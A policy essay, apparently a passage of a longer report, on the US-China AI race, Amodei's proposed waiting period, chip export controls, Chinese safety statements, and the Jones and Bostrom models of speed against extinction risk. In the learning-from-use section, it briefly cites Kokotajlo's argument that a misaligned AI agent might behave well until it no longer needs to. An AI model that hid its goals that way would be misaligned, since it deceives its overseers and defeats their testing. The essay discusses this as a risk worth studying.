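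The size of the American lead also depends on the test. According to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points in March 2026 on Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. Under the usual rating formula, people would prefer the American model only about 56 per cent of the time. But many users can't tell a good model from a better one when they ask easy questions. American and British testers later found Kimi K3, a Chinese model made by Moonshot, significantly worse at hacking than the latest American models. In late November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis' broad index of tests, while the leading Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Tom's Hardware reported that the gap between American and Chinese models could widen to nine months as Chinese labs lost access to rented chips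 and found American models harder to copy.

These estimates depend heavily on how much Chinese labs copy from American ones. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculated that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which by itself should put them about 13 months ahead. It estimated that Chinese labs close about half of that gap through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic says that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months.

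The second premise is therefore right that the lead is measured in months, but it leaves open how many months are enough. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead the country needed to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Some of them point to Chinese strengths other than frontier models, which Qian finds less important than they sound. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as America, but electricity cannot replace the advanced chips China lacks. And of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

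### What a waiting period would cost

Amodei has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build the next one, which makes the third premise easier to test. Suppose an American lab builds two models a year and all its progress stops during each wait. The lab would then lose 120 to 180 days a year, or about four to six months, to a rival that does not wait. The table shows how long different leads would last.

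| Lead at the start | What the rival does | Lead lost each year | Time until the lead is gone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | Does not wait | 4 to 6 months | 6 to 9 months |
| 7 months | Does not wait | 4 to 6 months | 14 to 21 months |
| 13 months | Does not wait | 4 to 6 months | 26 to 39 months |
| 7 months | Does not wait, but half of every American delay slows it too | 2 to 3 months | 28 to 42 months |
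| 7 months | Waits just as long | None | The lead stays the same |

On these assumptions, Sacks has a point. If Epoch's figure is right, a rule that binds only American labs could erase their lead in less than two years.

But researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait. If the new model would make research *s* times as fast as the old one, a wait of *w* days sets research back by *w* × (1 − 1/*s*) days. With a new model that made research one and a half times as fast, a 60-day wait would set it back 20 days and a 90-day wait 30. Two waits a year would then add up to 40 to 60 days, and a seven-month lead would last at least three and a half years. If the new model made research ten times as fast, the rule would set research back by nearly the full 120 to 180 days a year, and a rival with a similar model could pull away quickly. The delay would therefore be greatest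 once recursive self-improvement takes off, which is when Amodei most wants the wait.

The result also changes if a rival depends on American models. ChinaTalk compares Chinese labs to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. If American labs slow down, Chinese labs have fewer new models to copy and fewer proven methods to borrow. The table's assumption that half of each delay reaches China is only illustrative, but an American slowdown would clearly slow China too. Copying can also bring a lab close to the frontier more easily than past it, because a lab that has caught up has nothing left to copy and must rely on its own, much smaller supply of chips.

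ChinaTalk concludes that delaying public releases would probably preserve the American lead and might even widen it. That suggests a flaw in a waiting period that covers only a company's use of a new model in its own research. If Anthropic released a model on the first day of the wait, Chinese labs could start training on its answers while Anthropic's researchers were still forbidden to use it. Congress could avoid this by requiring the wait to end before the public release. The companies would lose some revenue, and perhaps some customers to cheap Chinese models, though ChinaTalk doubts that most of the lost business would go to China.

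American labs are also trying to stop the copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If the reduction lasts, the lead should grow towards 13 months, but American delays will also slow Chinese labs less. In the table, the two effects roughly cancel out.

If both countries agreed to wait and did so, neither would lose ground. But a Chinese lab might secretly ignore the agreement, which would put the United States back in the situation shown in the second row of the table, with a seven-month lead that would last 14 to 21 months. Inspectors would therefore need to catch a serious violation within about a year, though they would not have to catch every violation immediately.

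Most of the safety rules debated in American politics would delay developers far less than a mandatory wait. A developer can publish a safety plan, report an accident or give an evaluator access without stopping its research. Rules that make companies protect their models from theft would help preserve America's lead. The third premise is a serious objection to a long pause by America alone, which Amodei also opposes, but a weak objection to California's SB 53 or compulsory audits.

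### Chips

If every month of the American lead matters, so does what China gains from American chips. The Institute for Progress's estimate allows a rough comparison. If a sixteenfold advantage in computing power, or four doublings, is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three. A policy that let Chinese labs double their computing power would therefore shrink the American lead by about as much as one 90-day wait in which all progress stopped.

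The Trump administration has nevertheless loosened some controls. In August 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia resume selling certain downgraded chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, according to General's *Trump again claims Xi told him China won’t act on Taiwan*. In January 2026 it allowed sales of the much stronger H200, though Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying it to protect China's own chip industry. Sacks, who had said that every month counted, pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales. TweakTown's *White House AI czar says China is only 3-6 months behind* reported that he had also played down smuggling, saying that server racks are eight feet tall, weigh two tons and "don't walk out doors". 80,000 Hours describes one smuggling network that moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of chips, some of them under a made-up brand name.

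Renting was a bigger gap in the American rules, which banned the sale of Nvidia's best chips to Chinese companies but let the same companies rent them in data centres abroad. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on about 300 servers they had rented there and fly home with it. 80,000 Hours expects that by the end of 2027 about two-thirds of China's AI computing power will come from American chips, whether bought, rented or smuggled.

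The main defence of selling chips to China is that a ban pushes it to build its own. Trump said in November that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves". That may be true in the long run, but for now China can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines and is short of the fast memory that AI chips need. The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China does. Nvidia would probably not lose many sales under a ban, because it could sell the chips to American companies instead. Amazon says it cannot get enough computing power to meet its customers' demand this year or next.

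Policy moved closer to the argument late in 2026. The House had voted 369 to 22 in January to give the Commerce Department more power over remote access to chips, but the Senate had not acted. Banyan Hill's *The Nvidia Scandal Could Help America Win the AI Race* cites an Axios report that Trump approved tougher restrictions on suspected smuggling three times that year, and that officials accused Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department of delaying the restrictions. In November, after a scandal involving Nvidia and a Singapore-based company called Megaspeed, the department tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. The Chinese developer Zhipu reportedly delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. Trump then said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and could accept selling none, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*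 (2026). His cabinet was still divided. Lutnick favoured sales, while the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more hawkish.

For most of 2025 and 2026, the administration objected to safety rules because they would take months off the American lead over China, but it was willing to give up some of that lead by allowing chip sales. The race argument could still be right, since a hawk could consistently want both fast development and strict export controls. Amodei wants strict controls for a different reason. He thinks a larger lead would give American companies time to slow down safely.

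### Would China slow down too?

Trump's claim that China has no guardrails is wrong. In September 2026 China published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which describes a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and calls for vigilance in case it exceeds human control, according to Mint's *AI race*. On 3 November China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the Chinese outlet ifeng reported.

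Two weeks later, an article in *Qiushi* (November 2026), the Communist Party's theory journal, went further. Its author, writing as Qing Yuan, said that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop its own goals and even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

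The essay is weak evidence that China would accept limits on its own frontier models. Qing Yuan wants AI to stay under human control but doesn't call for slowing down, and attacks unnamed countries for imposing export controls in the name of security. Qing Yuan also recommends that countries build trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. That order makes diplomatic sense, but it could leave the most dangerous systems until last.

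Other Chinese responses have been more hostile. The state-run Global Times treated Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese models were advanced enough to pose the risks that worried American labs, and suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" to feel those risks. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". If Xu is right, China will take loss of control more seriously as its models improve, but that may not happen in time for an early agreement.

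The two governments have at least kept talking about AI. They had already discussed it in Geneva and agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons (The Standard, *Guardrails for the machine age*). Trump said he discussed AI safeguards with Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026 (Guldogan, 2026, *Trump says he discussed AI safeguards with China’s Xi*). In September he told the United Nations that America rejected the "globalist scheme to control AI" (Republic World, *‘Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence’*). But on 20 November, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, he said superintelligence "may be too super" and announced that they had agreed on "joint guardrails".

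Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's short account of the meeting added little, and Trump did not say what the guardrails would cover, when officials would negotiate them or how each country would check that the other was complying. Nothing public suggests that Xi has agreed to slow the development of frontier models. But the fourth premise is a prediction about how China would respond to an American offer to slow down together, and there is no public record of such an offer.

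## Fast deployment weighed against the cost of mistakes

Even if China built no AI, there would be a case for speed, because people go without cures and income while they wait. But mistakes also do harm, some of it permanent. How the two compare depends on whether the decision is how fast companies should build stronger models or how fast everyone else should use existing ones.

Politicians often treat developing AI and deploying it as a single decision, but either can happen without the other. A hospital can adopt a model already on sale without anyone training a new one, and a lab can train a model that no customer ever sees. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, leans towards fast development followed by a short pause before full deployment. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, wants nearly the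 reverse. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he wishes AI companies had automated other jobs first and "saved their own job for last". He would also like policymakers to limit how labs divide their computing power, for example 80 per cent for customers and 20 per cent for research.

The decision to deploy a model and the decision to develop the next one overlap when a lab uses its newest model for its own AI research, which is why Dario Amodei's proposed waiting period applies to internal use.

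### What delay costs

Bostrom measures the harm of delay in deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, each year of delay would mean tens of millions of preventable deaths.

That assumes cures would reach patients quickly. A commenter in a discussion of *The costs of caution* objects that designing a covid vaccine took far less time than testing, making and distributing it. But if trials take five years regardless, a cure found a year later still reaches patients a year later. The objection holds only if the trial system is already full and new drugs would have to wait.

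The medical evidence from 2026 is promising, but much of it concerns deployment. In September Insilico Medicine dosed the first patient in a final-stage trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years, and a stronger model would do little to shorten that. In October Microsoft AI published a study in which its diagnostic system got 83 per cent of very hard simulated cases right, compared with 36 per cent for generalist doctors using reference materials. If the system does nearly as well with real patients, some are already missing out on better diagnoses because hospitals are slow to adopt it, and a pause in training new models would not make that worse.

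Estimates of AI's economic benefit vary widely. *Forecasting the economic effects of AI* (2026) cites a Wharton model in which AI raises GDP by 1.5 per cent by 2035, and an OECD estimate that it could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the countries most exposed to it. If a year's delay only postponed these gains by a year, output would be about 0.15 per cent lower on the Wharton estimate and up to 1.3 per cent lower on the OECD's. A pause in training would reduce output by less, since businesses could keep finding uses for existing models.

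So far, productivity gains from AI have been hard to see in national statistics. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier, at the low end of the range of annual growth rates over the past two years. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, MIT Sloan reported in September. The Stanford economist Charles Jones calls AI probably the most transformative technology of the modern era but expects it to add only modestly to growth for a decade or two, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

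Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, by contrast, concludes that explosive growth could happen in more scenarios than its researchers had expected. If it did, delaying deployment would mean forgoing much larger benefits. But Jones (2023) points out in *The A.I. Dilemma* that the AI most likely to transform living standards is also the AI most likely to threaten human survival, so anyone who cites the benefits of superintelligence to argue for speed must also account for its risks.

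### Learning from use, and writing rules early

People find many of a product's faults only by using it. This is a good argument for deploying existing models, because somebody will notice their usual faults, such as a wrong diagnosis or a broken program. The argument also has some force for development. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study a system with the abilities they are worried about. He also warns that if chips and algorithms keep improving during a long pause, AI could leap forward when the pause ends, and nobody would have had practice living with the models in between.

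Kokotajlo answers that some failures stay hidden until it is too late. An AI agent that knows its goals differ from its developers' has a reason to behave well until it no longer needs to. Millions of satisfied customers would then be weak evidence about what it would do with more power.

Rules made early can also be badly designed. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered, or drive the work into military programmes and less cooperative countries. Clumsy regulation might produce what he calls "safety theater", which slows useful applications without addressing the real dangers. Colorado's retreat from its first AI law is a mild example of how hard it is to regulate well at an early stage.

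This argument works better against detailed technical requirements than against rules in general. Incident reports give legislators the knowledge they lack, and a reporting duty is fairly easy to repeal. Waiting also carries a risk. Bostrom thinks a pause would be most useful late, just before companies deploy a very powerful system. If a government hasn't created the legal power to order a pause by then, it will end up improvising, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic's models in June.

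### Fixed costs and regulatory capture

David Sacks has complained that fixed compliance costs favour large labs, and simple arithmetic supports him. If every developer had to spend $5 million a year on compliance, that would be 0.01 per cent of revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales and 10 per cent for one with $50 million.

Thresholds remove most of this problem for frontier models. The FRONTIER Act would require annual audits only from developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For a developer at that threshold, the same $5 million a year would add 1.5 per cent to its spending. The complaint is more serious for rules on use, because thousands of small firms adapt and sell AI tools, while very few companies can afford to train a frontier model. Sacks was defending the "long tail of small custom models" inside businesses, and a badly drafted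 law could easily cover them.

A licensing rule is also easier for industry to capture than a duty to publish a safety plan, because only the licence can keep companies out of the market. The agency that grants licences will need experts, many of whom work for the leading labs or used to, and those labs could help to write a test that suits their own models. Kevin Hassett's idea of approving AI like medicines would therefore need much stronger protection against capture than SB 53 does.

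Amodei's waiting period would be an odd way to exploit smaller rivals, because it would most burden the company whose new model speeds up research the most, which is probably the leader. It could still help the leader by making it harder for others to overtake. That is a reason to let outsiders set the length of the wait, but it is not evidence about whether a wait would make AI safer.

### The case for caution

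A company that launches a dangerous AI system too early may not be able to take it back, whereas a late launch loses it some revenue. A company can withdraw a model it hosts more easily than one whose weights it has released. Nobody could reverse human extinction. Bostrom replies that deaths during a delay are irreversible too. He is right, but humanity can recover from a wrong decision to wait. Jones notes that his own model treats losing 10 per cent of the population for certain as equivalent to a 10 per cent chance of losing everyone, and that many people feel the second is worse.

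Unlike a patient who can refuse an AI diagnosis, nobody can opt out of the risk from a superintelligence that escapes control. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *Full speed ahead!* that nobody should build one without the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population". No institution could easily organise such a vote, and delay also harms people who didn't choose it, above all the old and the seriously ill. Still, his argument is a good one against letting a few executives decide, though it hardly applies to the ordinary use of existing models.

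Competition makes the problem worse, because a company bears only part of the harm it might cause. Suppose a safety test costs a lab $200 million in delayed sales and lowers the chance of a $100 billion accident by one percentage point. The test is worth $1 billion to society. But if the lab would go bankrupt after paying out $10 billion, the test is worth only $100 million to its owners, who save money by skipping it. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) includes a future in which growth is substantial but developers neglect safety because they are racing.

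The voluntary delays of autumn 2026 suggest that labs have other reasons to be careful, including their reputations and their employees' consciences. A mandatory test would also assure each lab that its rivals were taking the same precaution.

The most business-friendly argument for caution is that it can build trust, and this argument applies mostly to deployment. If distrust slows the adoption of AI, as the Trump administration accepted in its Action Plan, credible testing might speed it up. Testing would probably do little to reduce opposition to data centres, which mostly has other causes.

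### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* puts the benefits and the risk into one calculation. He supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year, five times America's long-run rate, and that each year of using it carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. He made up the risk figures for illustration. Society should keep using the AI as long as

v(c) ≤ g/δ

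where *g* is the growth that AI brings, *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, and *v(c)* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, and average consumption is about $40,000, so *v* is roughly 6.

If the AI adds 10 percentage points to yearly growth and carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, the ratio of extra growth to risk (*g*/*δ*) is 10 and society should start using it. If the risk is 2 per cent, the ratio is 5 and society should never start. More generally, the yearly risk has to be below a sixth of the extra growth. By that rule, even the OECD's highest estimate of extra growth, 1.3 percentage points a year, would justify an extinction risk of only about 0.2 per cent a year.

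When to stop depends on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with a number called *γ* (gamma). If *γ* is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. If *γ* is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being approaches a ceiling. In both cases richer people have more to lose by dying, so *v* rises as consumption grows, and society should stop when *v* reaches 10.

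With *γ* at 1, *v* rises with the natural logarithm of consumption, so consumption must grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, for *v* to go from 6 to 10. That takes 40 years, during which the chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.01 × 40), or 33 per cent. With *γ* at 2, *v* equals 7*c* − 1, where *c* is consumption relative to today's, and it reaches 10 when consumption is only 57 per cent higher. That takes 4.5 years, with a 4 per cent chance of extinction.

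Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk taken when society adopts the AI. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting, assuming that, without AI, consumption would grow by 2 per cent a year and people would live 100 years on average.

| What AI brings if it goes well | *γ* just above 1 | *γ* = 2 | *γ* = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 per cent growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
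| 10 per cent growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Unlimited income at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Unlimited income and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

When *γ* is 2, unlimited wealth adds little to well-being, which is 6 today on Jones's scale and can never exceed 7. Longer life is worth much more, because extra years don't lose value the way extra income does. Jones finds the results for *γ* of 1 or less unappealing, since they would justify almost any risk of extinction in exchange for unlimited income, and much of the economic literature uses higher values. If he is right, higher income alone can justify only a small risk, and the case for taking a large one depends on medical advances that extend life.

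The model compares using AI with never using it. It leaves out the case where a lab could spend two years making the same system safer, and Jones acknowledges that waiting might be best in that case.

### Bostrom's model of timing

Bostrom considers that question, counting only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would increase average remaining life as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. If AI added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent.

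He compares the choice to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. But a patient can sometimes wait for a better surgeon, and safety research makes waiting more attractive. In his basic timing model, waiting is worthwhile until the chance of catastrophe falls to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

where *m₀* is today's yearly death rate (1/40), *m₁* is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* measures how fast safety work lowers the risk. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, *r* is about 0.105 and the launch should come when the risk is down to 19 per cent. If it falls by half each year, people should hold out for about 3 per cent. The table shows the resulting waits.

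| Chance of catastrophe if launched now | Wait if the risk falls 10% a year | Wait if it falls 50% a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | None | 7 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

Bostrom's argument for speed still allows considerable delay. At a 20 per cent risk, the upper end of Geoffrey Hinton's estimate, the optimal delay in Bostrom's model is similar to the extra year or two Amodei hoped for. Discounting future years by 3 per cent a year lengthens the eight-month wait to 2.6 years.

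Bostrom's more detailed versions include the burst of safety progress he expects once a very capable system exists, and the best choice in them is often to pause for months or a few years at that point. If tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, he would launch early when the results are good and wait when they are bad, rather than set a launch date in advance. This policy works only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

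Häggström objects that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* ignores future generations, and that ordinary people would think it mad to accept a large chance of everyone's death in return for a thousand-year life. A defender of the paper answered a similar criticism by saying that governments give little weight to people not yet conceived. That describes politics fairly, but it is a poor reason to ignore those people when the decision is about whether they will exist. Bostrom himself warns readers of the online version not to fixate on the numbers, and says that an overall judgment would have to include other important factors.

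Jones and Bostrom reach different answers mainly because Jones starts with income and Bostrom starts with years of life. When Jones also assumes that the death rate halves, the risk he would accept at *γ* = 2 rises from 4.9 to 29 per cent. The answer therefore depends heavily on whether longer lives require superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that if weaker AI produced effective treatments for ageing, people could reasonably wait much longer for the risk to fall. By his reasoning, getting existing models into medical research and hospitals quickly reduces the harm of building their successors slowly.

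### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and Sayash Kapoor doubt that superintelligence is the right thing to plan for. They class AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming a separate species with its own plans. They treat the invention of new methods, the development of useful products and the spread of those products through the economy as distinct processes. In fields where errors are dangerous, they expect the use of AI to lag behind its abilities by decades, because institutions, training and regulation take time to change.

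If they are right, much of the argument about speed is misplaced. A faster training run would not bring large economic gains much sooner, and society would have time to deal with problems as they appeared. They also think some precautions against superintelligence would do harm. Keeping powerful models in a few hands might help contain a rogue system, but it concentrates power, and they worry more about people misusing AI than about that risk. In a passage quoted by a reader of Astral Codex Ten, they argue that a compromise between the two approaches is unlikely to work, except for measures such as transparency that help in either case.

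The economic record of 2026 fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view fairly well. Even Jack Clark grants, in the Import AI issue *AI oversight is difficult*, that most economic data show nothing unusual, though he cannot reconcile this with what the technology can do. But the slow spread of AI through hospitals and banks does not protect against hackers, who can use a new model without a committee's approval, or against accidents during a lab's own tests, such as the Hugging Face breach. Narayanan and Kapoor are more convincing about how soon AI will change the economy than about how soon it could do serious damage.

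### Plan A

The most detailed proposal from the other side is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 and better known as Plan A. The group's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, ended badly, and JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Plan A describes what the group thinks governments should do. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, until 2040.

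The two governments would control the supply of new AI chips, track down nearly all existing ones and move them into data centres that both sides could inspect. Companies would publish their research methods and keep their customers' conversations private. The two countries would jointly raise a limit on the capability of released models, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. People would then use those models, under heavy guard, to work out how to build smarter ones safely. If the agreement collapsed, each side could destroy the computing power the other had added since signing it.

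Plan A is presented to people who want speed as a slower path that would still bring the benefits of AI sooner than their own approach. In its scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year in the mid-2030s, and only 8 per cent of Americans still have paid work. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, says that if the investor Marc Andreessen wants a cure for cancer by 2050, Plan A would deliver one by 2035. Alexander also opposes waiting too long, because treaties break down, a country might hide some of its chips, and dangerous models will eventually run on much cheaper hardware.

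This only answers someone who already believes in very powerful AI. Alexander admits that he is "wrong about everything" if AI will produce only a few clever inventions in the 2040s. He adds that none of it matters much in that case. Some of his readers disagreed, because a slowdown would then delay useful inventions without any benefit. The journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote of an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful and those, like himself, who don't. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz tells anyone who doubts that superintelligence is coming soon to oppose the plan and say so plainly.

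A limit on AI's abilities partly bridges this gap, since it restricts nothing if AI never reaches it. The inspections cost money either way, but Kokotajlo puts the first monitoring hardware at a few billion dollars, adding perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. The political risk is harder to estimate, because officials with the power to inspect every large data centre could abuse it. One sceptical reader offered to accept limits once AI-driven growth passed 10 per cent a year or AI had put 20 per cent of people out of work. Those triggers might come too late, because a lab can automate its own research before AI has much effect on the rest of the economy.

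Plan A's authors give it, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Even if governments carried it out, Kokotajlo sees about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe. In Jones's one-off gamble with *γ* at 2, that risk would be far too high for wealth alone, but acceptable if AI also halved the death rate. Kokotajlo defends the plan on the grounds that every alternative is worse. He thinks that under present conditions people are more likely than not to lose control of AI.
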